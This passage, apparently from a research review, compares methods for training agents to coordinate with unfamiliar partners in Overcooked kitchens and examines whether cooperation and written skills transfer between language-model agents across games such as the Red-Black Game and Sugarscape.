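A new partner can cause trouble by following different conventions. The partner can also lead an agent into situations it has never practised, even if their plans are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even indicates which animal she saw. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

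Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a button, because every button works. But when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped partners between them, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

They then tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind. Ten agents trained by self-play, but each game started from a situation taken from games between different agents in the group. No agent trained with another, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average returns.

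| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | With a stranger | Varied starts, with a copy | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In two of the kitchens, strangers cooperate well from the start. In Forced Coordination, varying the starting situations closed 87% of the gap between playing with copies and playing with strangers. It closed only 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, a small kitchen that the cooks walk around in a circle. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. But they suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies,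 so a clash of conventions may explain part of the gap that remains there.

### Billions of kitchens, one policy

Cross-Environment Cooperation, or CEC, is the method that Jha and colleagues propose. The usual remedy for private conventions is to train an agent with many different partners in one kitchen. CEC keeps the agent's copy as its only partner and changes the kitchen instead. If $S(\pi', \pi, m)$ is the expected return when policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ cook together in kitchen $m$, the two objectives are

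$$J_{partners}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\big[S(\pi', \pi, m)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad J_{kitchens}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[S(\pi, \pi, m)\big],$$

where $P$ is a population of partners and $M$ is a distribution of kitchens. A generator creates each kitchen as follows:

1. Pick one of the five standard kitchens at random and remove everything except the walls and counters.
2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point in places that at least one cook can reach.
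3. Put a second set of the same objects on any counters still free.
4. Choose starting positions for the cooks. If a divider splits the kitchen, put one cook on each side.
5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time, and surround it with walls to make a 9-by-9 grid.
6. Start again if the objects stand where they do in one of the test kitchens.

The generator can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, enough for roughly ten million games, so it saw only a tiny fraction of the possible kitchens. The test kitchens are only partly new to it, because the generator excludes the standard arrangements of objects but not the standard walls. About a fifth of the training kitchens had the walls of Counter Circuit.

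Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three methods that train in a single kitchen, also for 3 billion steps:

- IPPO is plain self-play.
- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) first trains a population of self-play agents and saves them at several stages of learning. It then trains one agent to work with all of them, weak and strong.
- E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that often acts at random, and adds a network that predicts the partner's next action.

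In a smaller game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid. They earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares and lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" is as good as the reverse. Self-play agents that were trained separately often clash. FCP agents do better because they have trained with partners that follow each convention, but they fail when the squares move. CEC agents trained on random positions that excluded the fixed version.

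The CEC agents scored 0.931 with strangers on the fixed version, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. The difference is about 1.6 steps in a 100-step game, lost in working out who goes where. When the agents could see only the squares next to them, CEC scored 0.74, FCP 0.61 and self-play 0.03.

### Unseen kitchens and unseen partners

In Overcooked, FCP and E3T agents scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens, although they could make soup in the kitchens where they had trained. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn a sequence of movements, such as walking to the third tile from the left and interacting, rather than the recipe. CEC agents could cook in the new kitchens with unfamiliar partners. In the five standard kitchens, they averaged 131 points, or between six and seven soups. This was more than agents from any of the three single-kitchen methods averaged, even though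 those agents had trained there.

Training CEC agents for another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen improved their cross-play there but made them worse in the generated kitchens. The same trade-off between a familiar task and new ones appeared in the warehouse and Capture the Flag experiments.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* and did not reproduce the advantage over FCP. The table shows their cross-play returns, with their own method, SBC, in the last column.

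| Kitchen | IPPO | FCP | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |

FCP beat CEC in four of the five kitchens, although it trained for 30 million steps per kitchen and CEC trained for 3 billion in total. Part of CEC's weakness comes from poor cooking rather than poor coordination. In Counter Circuit, two copies of a CEC agent earned a return of 82, compared with 158 for two copies of an IPPO agent. However, the CEC agent kept 63% of its return with a new partner, while the IPPO agent kept 20%.

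This comparison is somewhat doubtful because Kang and colleagues list five procedural environments in their settings for CEC. If that means five kitchens rather than five sets of walls, their CEC agents trained on far less variety than the original CEC agents.

SBC creates variety within a single kitchen by training partners that lose points for entering a chosen situation, such as a stretch of corridor, so each partner has to find another way to make soup. The agent itself trains without penalties, half of the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, its cross-play return fell from 168 to 38 without the penalised partners and to 69 without the copies. This suggests that the agent needs both competent practice and partners with other habits. But SBC has to be trained again for every kitchen, and the researchers tuned it for each one.

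### Eighty people in two kitchens

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played several 200-step games, with a different kind of agent in each and in random order, and then rated the agent on seven questions. CEC earned more reward with these partners than FCP did ($p < 0.001$), although FCP had trained in the kitchen and CEC hadn't. CEC earned less than E3T, which had also trained there.

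People ranked the agents differently in their ratings. They rated CEC highest for adapting to them, consistency, coordination and enjoyment, and found it the least frustrating. The version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen scored significantly higher than FCP and E3T (both $p < 0.01$). FCP and IPPO agents that had trained in some other kitchen were the most frustrating partners.

CEC agents also had the fewest collisions with people, which may explain why people liked them even though they helped make fewer soups than E3T did. Jha and colleagues noticed that CEC agents tended to move out of a player's way even when this reduced the reward. They think CEC adapts to people who play badly, while E3T may focus too much on the score.

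### General norms or a more robust policy

Practising in many kitchens with a copy of itself can prepare an agent to work with strangers. Jha and colleagues argue that an agent can't memorise a fixed routine for millions of kitchens, so it has to learn general norms, such as dividing up roles and avoiding collisions. A stranger who learned in the same way will have learned similar norms.

The simpler explanation is that the agent has practised in so many situations that few things a new partner does are new to it. Their own definition of the problem fits this well, because all kitchens share the same rules and rewards and differ only in the starting state. Training across kitchens is therefore, formally, training in one large game with very varied starts. Gessler and colleagues did this on a smaller scale when they varied the starts within one kitchen.

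Three pieces of evidence could help decide between these explanations. The first is the collision count, but an agent that often stands aside will collide less whatever it has learned, and will also cook less. Collisions per soup, which Kang and colleagues count in their own study, would therefore be a fairer measure.

A map of where the agents walk in Counter Circuit shows that IPPO agents follow a fixed route and use at most one pot. The CEC agent spreads out over the whole kitchen, spends the most time near the pots, piles and serving point, and can work with both the clockwise and the anticlockwise IPPO agent. Its policy isn't tied to one route, as both explanations predict. But Jha and colleagues point out that an agent moving at random would also spread out.

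The best evidence that CEC agents adapt to their partners is that they need memory. Without a recurrent layer, which lets a network remember earlier steps of a game, they failed to learn either Overcooked or the game with the green squares. A robust policy that only reacts to the current situation shouldn't need memory. But the agents failed while training with copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show that they use memory to work out what a new partner is doing.

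Keeping out of the way is also an unusual norm because it helps whoever the partner is, so an agent can learn it without any agreement. It is harder to choose between two good options when the better one depends on the partner, and the standard kitchens contain few such choices. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), these kitchens offer only onions and one recipe, so a cook can be uncertain only about where the partner will go.

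Gessler and colleagues built kitchens where training from varied starts is not enough for agents to cooperate with new partners. In one, only one cook can see which recipe the customers want, and the pair can't make the right soup unless the other cook gets that information. Self-play pairs invented signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. With varied starts, an agent paired with its copy earned 156, but agents that had not trained together earned −17, because they had learned different signals and wrong soups carry a penalty. Testing CEC in kitchens like these would show whether it learns anything beyond robustness.

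### Cross Environment Co-Play

If CEC agents still have private habits, training with several of them should help. Jha and colleagues tried to add partner variety by combining CEC with E3T, so that the partner acted at random half the time. The cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to adding noise to constantly changing kitchens, which probably requires a larger network and longer training.

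Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use competent partners instead of random ones. Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), came out in November 2026 and works in two stages:

1. Train several agents separately with CEC, and save an early, a middle and a late version of each. In Overcooked, six agents supply partners and two more serve as strangers for testing.
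2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent, the cooperator, with a randomly chosen partner in a randomly generated kitchen in each game.

The cooperator therefore maximises $\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M,\, \pi' \sim P}[S(\pi', \pi, m)]$, which averages over kitchens and partners. Its network must also predict the kitchen's next state from what it has seen so far and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner's move, so predicting it well requires some idea of what the partner will do.

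The researchers first tested CECP on a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if they both stand on the same one of two goals. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. CEC agents handled new positions well with a familiar partner, but did worse with a stranger. When both the positions and the partner were new, CEC earned about half as much as CECP. Partner variety clearly helped here by addressing a weakness that layout variety had left in place.

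In Overcooked, CECP scored higher in cross-play than CEC and five other methods in the five standard kitchens, even though the single-kitchen methods had trained there. It also beat CEC in 100 other unseen kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed. It again did best when paired with networks trained to copy recorded human players.

Seventy-three people then played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than the others in both kitchens. People also rated it highest for adapting to them and lowest for frustration and for getting in their way. The six didn't include SBC or E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, so this doesn't establish CECP as the best partner for people in kitchens where other methods can train.

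In the Overcooked comparison, CECP also differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction step. Zhang and colleagues found that CECP did worse in cross-play without the prediction step, so the step accounts for some of the gain. The comparison doesn't include a CEC agent with the same prediction step, which would show how much the partners contribute. CECP takes about seven times as much training in total as CEC, because its six partners and the cooperator train for 3 billion steps each, though the cooperator trains no longer than a CEC agent.

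The evidence for adaptation is stronger for CECP than for CEC. A simple classifier could identify from the cooperator's internal state whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent produced no comparable result.

The cooperator also acts differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the cooperator is carrying an onion. With a skilled partner, it drops the onion in the right pot, which is nearer, apparently relying on the partner to finish filling it. With a weak partner, it walks to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues compared many such situations and found that, for every cooperator in all five kitchens, the choice of action depended on the partner's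 skill more than chance would explain.

### Conventions that survive many kitchens

One might expect training on more kitchens to remove conventions, just as training on battles of other sizes removes firing rules that work at only one size. Always walking clockwise is as good as any other habit in a symmetrical kitchen, but it wastes time in a kitchen where the onions are a step away in the other direction. A rule that is optimal in every kitchen has to take the shorter way, so two agents who each learn that rule will agree even if they have never trained together.

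This argument has a gap, because an agent can see which kitchen it is in and could learn a separate habit for each. Suppose ten of the training kitchens are symmetrical, so clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good in each. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ optimal policies for those ten kitchens, and two agents that hadn't trained together would still choose different directions in about half of the kitchens. Adding kitchens reduces the number of optimal policies only if most kitchens make one direction better and the agent has to use one rule for all of them, for instance because it can't memorise so many. Even the shortest-way rule doesn't settle which direction to take where both are equally good.

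Jha and colleagues tested a version of the green-square game in which agents could earn the reward on a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones, so there were four good arrangements instead of two. CEC's score with strangers fell from 0.931 to 0.404 in the fixed version and from 0.966 to 0.446 in random ones. Training with varied positions no longer came close to solving the problem, though CEC still did better than FCP, which scored 0.251 in the fixed version and almost nothing in the random ones.

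The partners in CECP show the same thing in Overcooked. They all trained across generated kitchens, but when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some prefer to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently eight agents from each method act in the same situations, where 0 means all eight choose alike. Averaged over the five kitchens, the CEC-trained partners scored 0.299, and FCP's partners, each trained in a single kitchen, scored 0.309.

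Layout variety therefore hardly reduced the differences overall, though the effect varied by kitchen. In Coordination Ring the score was 0.245, compared with 0.384 for FCP's partners, but in Asymmetric Advantages it was 0.387, compared with 0.242. Some of these differences are harmless, since two cooks can take different steps and still work together.

Self-play doesn't always produce habits that work only with copies of the same agent. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that separately trained driving agents, moved from Boston to Singapore, did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. Similarly, on the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Kang and colleagues' IPPO agents earned 500 with copies of themselves and 499 with unfamiliar partners.

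Where several conventions remain, an agent has to find out which one its partner follows. *ConventionPlay* (2026) argues that agents often can't avoid conventions, especially with people, whose behaviour is guided by social norms, and should learn to recognise and join whichever one they meet. CECP partly does this by training with partners who have different habits. But Zhang and colleagues could read only the partner's general skill from the cooperator's internal state, and they say that it doesn't capture finer details of what a particular partner intends. Skill doesn't show which convention a partner follows, because a cook who moves clockwise can be as skilled as one who moves anticlockwise.

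## Cooperation between language-model agents carried to a new setting

The cooks, marines and robots described so far had to learn how to act before they could cooperate well. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and immediately make a legal move. Researchers turn the model into an agent by describing the situation to it in words and carrying out the action it writes.

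Language-model agents may know how to cooperate but still not do it, because each gains by letting the others down. They may also share a goal but lack a good method for reaching it. Transfer can address the first problem by making a model more willing to cooperate, usually by adjusting its weights, and the second by supplying a written procedure. A person can read and edit such a procedure, unlike the skills that HiSSD and SD-CQL extract from recordings, which are lists of numbers inside a network.

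### From a voting game to a trading world

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a model to cooperate in one game and then put it in a very different one without further training. The source task is the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five agents play ten rounds. Each round, each team picks Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). The table gives the team's points, then its opponent's.

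| | Opponent plays Black | Opponent plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays Black | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| Team plays Red | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

A team earns 3 points more by playing Red than by playing Black, whatever the opponent does, but if both teams play Red, both lose points. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much. Two teams that always play Black therefore score 150 in total, the maximum, and two that always play Red score −150. Before each choice, the five teammates take turns recommending a colour and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote.

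The researchers wrote seven stories around these payoffs, such as two countries choosing between a shared climate fund and their own flood barriers, and kept one abstract version. The training went as follows:

1. They tried seven models on the game and chose the most cooperative, Kimi-K2, as the teacher and the least cooperative, Qwen3-14B, as the student.
2. Kimi-K2 wrote example speeches for 10,000 games set in five of the stories, against opponents that ranged from always cooperating to always defecting. Its instructions required each speech to answer teammates' points, consider everyone's welfare, stay cooperative after exploitation and end with a vote to cooperate.
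3. They discarded speeches that argued for retaliation or looked only at the score.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to reproduce the rest.

On the abstract version and the two unused stories, one trained agent among four untrained copies of Qwen3-14B raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. Five trained agents reached 95.6%. Five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning problems reached only 31%, so the content of the speeches mattered and fine-tuning alone does not explain the gain. Part of the gain could still come from a habit of voting A, because the cooperative option is labelled A in all five training stories and both unused ones. That habit would not explain cooperation in the abstract version, which labels the options with colours, or in the target game, which has no option A.

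The target task is Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid for 100 steps. They gather sugar and spice, use some of both at every step, and die if either runs out. About half need a lot of sugar and little spice, and the others need the reverse. An agent's starting stock of the resource it needs most lasts only 11 to 28 steps. When two neighbours meet, they chat, negotiate an exchange, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Agents that don't starve die of old age after 60 to 100 steps.

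Hsing and colleagues compared 100 trained agents with 100 untrained ones. They gave all the agents the same instructions to exploit others, with naive people described as opportunities and trust as a liability.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan (steps) | 72.4 | 44.3 |
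| Wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |
| Change in moral leaning, on a scale from −1 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic) | +0.046 | +0.002 |

The change in leaning is tiny, given that a single encounter can move the score by 0.1. Both populations started at −0.8, so the trained agents stayed firmly on the selfish side. The other four differences are large, but they mostly have one cause, which is that an agent that can't trade soon starves and leaves little behind.

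The trained agents were told to accumulate as much as possible, and they died three times as rich as the untrained agents, so the comparison also doesn't show them resisting selfish instructions at a cost to themselves. Even a competent exploiter should trade often when each agent needs what its neighbour has. The trade figure doesn't distinguish between agents keeping promises and agreeing on terms in the first place. The researchers report no Sugarscape result for the model fine-tuned on general reasoning, a result that would show how much any fine-tuning helps there.

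### What the two games share

In a Dec-POMDP the whole team shares one reward. In the Red-Black Game and Sugarscape each side has its own, so the optimal behaviour depends on whose reward counts. The joint policy with the highest total reward is for both teams to play Black in the Red-Black Game, and in Sugarscape it includes offering useful exchanges and honouring them. The two games have no actions in common, but they share a rule for choosing among actions, which is to take the option with the highest total reward for the group even when cheating would give the individual more.

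A player who counts only its own payoff in a single encounter does best by choosing Red in one game and breaking its promise in the other. The games therefore also share a selfish optimum, and the training data determine whether a model learns to defect or cooperate. When Hsing and colleagues trained a model on arguments for defecting, a single copy of it cut cooperation among LLaMA-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%.

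In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that willingness to cooperate carries over. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. They selected examples that looked ahead to later rounds, whatever the decision, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model then played three other games without further training, with the last 80 rounds in view. Cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in a game of trust, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim a sum and the lower claim earns a bonus. The cooperative option had different labels in these games, so a memorised label is unlikely to explain the increase. With some shorter histories, however, 12% to 25% of the Traveler's Dilemma runs collapsed into undercutting.

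All of these games set a player's own gain against the group's. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games in an earlier experiment of this kind were too similar to prove generalisation, and this criticism partly applies here. A model can also carry over an ability without becoming more willing to cooperate. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models by self-play in both cooperative and competitive games, and reports that they performed better in general multi-agent systems.

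### A few trained agents among other models

A trained agent might also make its untrained partners more cooperative. Hsing and colleagues put their trained Qwen agents into five-member Red-Black teams with two models from other developers. The table shows cooperation rates in percent over five games.

| Trained agents | LLaMA: abstract | LLaMA: trade story | LLaMA: computing story | Mistral: abstract | Mistral: trade story | Mistral: computing story |
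|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 36 | 46 | 42 |
| 1 | 90 | 94 | 92 | 79 | 66 | 52 |
| 2 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 76 | 63 | 77 |
| 3 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 84 |

One trained agent helped in every column, but adding more did not always help. Mistral teams had slightly lower rates with two trained agents than with one on the abstract game and the trade story, and adding a fourth lowered the rate in both stories for both models. Five games are too few to tell these drops from chance. For Mistral with two trained agents, the standard deviation was 27 points on both the abstract game and the trade story. Three trained agents hold a majority of the votes, so only the rows with one or two can show persuasion.

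To test persuasion, the researchers had trained agents announce their votes without giving reasons. With one trained agent among four untrained Qwen agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, which suggests that the arguments mattered. With three or four trained agents, cooperation was 50%, which is odd because they still had enough votes to decide alone. The average total score in those games was 0, the result when one team always cooperates and the other always defects, so the 50% may be an average over both teams.

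In Sugarscape, agents meet in pairs. The researchers mixed untrained agents given neutral instructions with trained agents given altruistic ones, so the two groups differed in both instructions and weights. Neutral agents completed 76% to 83% of their encounters with altruists, but this willingness hardly spread to encounters between neutral agents. The completion rate between two neutral agents was 34.8% with no altruists present, 34.5% when altruists made up a fifth of the population, 30.2% at two fifths and 38.2% at half.

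The population that was half altruists stood out only late in the simulation. From step 61 to step 80, its neutral pairs completed 55.3% of their encounters, compared with 17.9% in the population without altruists and 9.7% in the population that was one-fifth altruists. Three quarters of the neutral agents starved in the population without altruists, so the late figures may rest on few encounters. In the Red-Black Game, where everyone hears every speech, a single trained agent brought teams of 10 and 15 to 98% or more.

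### Lessons that teach distrust

Text alone can also change how willing agents are to cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version and a short public goods game. After each game, another model wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the agents' instructions for the next game. The target task was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another.

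Groups with these lessons earned 153.6 tokens on average, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups that started with the target game. Defecting was the individually rational choice in the short source games, and agents carried that strategy into the longer target game, where cooperation could earn more. One agent concluded from the lessons that it should defect starting in the first round. This is negative transfer without a change to any model weights.

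When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, average earnings rose to 251.1 and the share of reasoning that showed this pessimism fell from 62% to under 5%. However, the reported cooperation rate was 0% with both kinds of advice, so it's unclear how much of the increase in earnings came from cooperation.

### Swapping written procedures

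A written procedure helps with a job that every member of the team already wants done. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASkills*, describe such a team as a Dec-POMDP in which the model's weights stay fixed and only the agents' skill libraries change:

$$\max_{K_1,\dots,K_N} \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big],$$

where $K_i$ is agent $i$'s library, $\tau$ is the record of one attempt and $R$ is the team's reward. A skill here is a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and instructions.

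*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such libraries work on a task other than the one they came from. The study used two question-answering tasks and a team of two agents, the second of which gives the final answer. In HotpotQA, the agents combine facts from passages they are given. In LoCoMo, one agent searches a long conversation by keyword and the other answers from what the search finds. One skill learned on LoCoMo instructs the searcher to fetch the next line whenever it finds a question. Without this skill, a team looking for a man's favourite pizza found the question but missed the reply, "Pepperoni of course!", which doesn't contain the word "pizza".

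GRSE attempts each training question four times with the same libraries and compares the attempts to find which agent's skill needs changing. MASkills judges a skill from one attempt at a time, so a harmful skill can get credit for a success it didn't cause. Both methods reject an edit if it lowers the score on separate validation questions by more than a small margin.

Ma and colleagues then swapped the final libraries between HotpotQA and LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, which require several pieces of evidence. The scores, averaged over three training runs, measure word overlap between the team's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

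| Libraries | LoCoMo | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 80.7 |
| GRSE, learned on the other task | 51.5 | 82.5 |
| GRSE, learned on the same task | 53.4 | 83.7 |
| MASkills, learned on the other task | 50.2 | 82.7 |
| MASkills, learned on the same task | 46.7 | 80.6 |

GRSE's transferred libraries kept about 40% of the gain from learning on LoCoMo itself and 60% of the gain from learning on HotpotQA itself. The transferred gains were only 1.3 points on LoCoMo, or about two more correct answers out of 156, and 1.8 points on HotpotQA, or nine more out of 500. These results are good evidence that the transferred libraries did no harm, but weak evidence that they helped.

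For MASkills, the transferred libraries beat those learned on the target by 3.5 and 2.1 points. This gap mostly reflects the weakness of the libraries learned on the target, which were worse than no library on LoCoMo and no better than none on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues found that MASkills' edits often made the team fail questions it had previously answered correctly. Yao and colleagues themselves report that transferred skills helped on every pair they tried, including from GAIA, a set of web-browsing and tool-use tasks, to HotpotQA. In that example, though, they compare with prompting methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't separate the effect of the skills from that of the team.

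In this setting, two tasks share optimal behaviour when one set of libraries is nearly the best available for both. GRSE's transferred libraries scored within 1.9 and 1.2 points of the ones it learned on the target, though nobody knows how far those are from the best possible. The tasks may have only a modest amount in common. Both reward short answers that match the expected wording, and in one training run, four of the seven skills GRSE learned on HotpotQA were rules for formatting the answer. Nearly half of its LoCoMo skills, across all question types, were for searching, which HotpotQA doesn't require. Nobody tested which transferred skills made the difference.

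The swap covers one pair of similar tasks, with one model and a team of two. Text may transfer less well between agents with different roles. *RELIC* (2026) warns that a principle can be mistranslated, or stop applying, when the receiving agent observes different things.

Further training may repair a transferred skill library that contains harmful or irrelevant skills. Ma and colleagues mixed such skills with useful ones and continued training on LoCoMo's single-hop questions. GRSE raised the score from 60.6 to 66.9, level with the score for the useful skills alone, while MASkills ended at 58.4. They ran each method only once.

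Tests on single agents cover a few more pairs of source and target tasks. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports that a skill for persistent searching, learned on the question-answering benchmark SealQA and reused unchanged, raised the score on another benchmark, BrowseComp, by 5.3 percentage points. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested agents' written memories from HotpotQA on checking factual claims, and memories from household tasks on science experiments. Only two of the methods it compared helped in both transfers when the agents kept adding new experience, and some of the others did worse than an empty memory.
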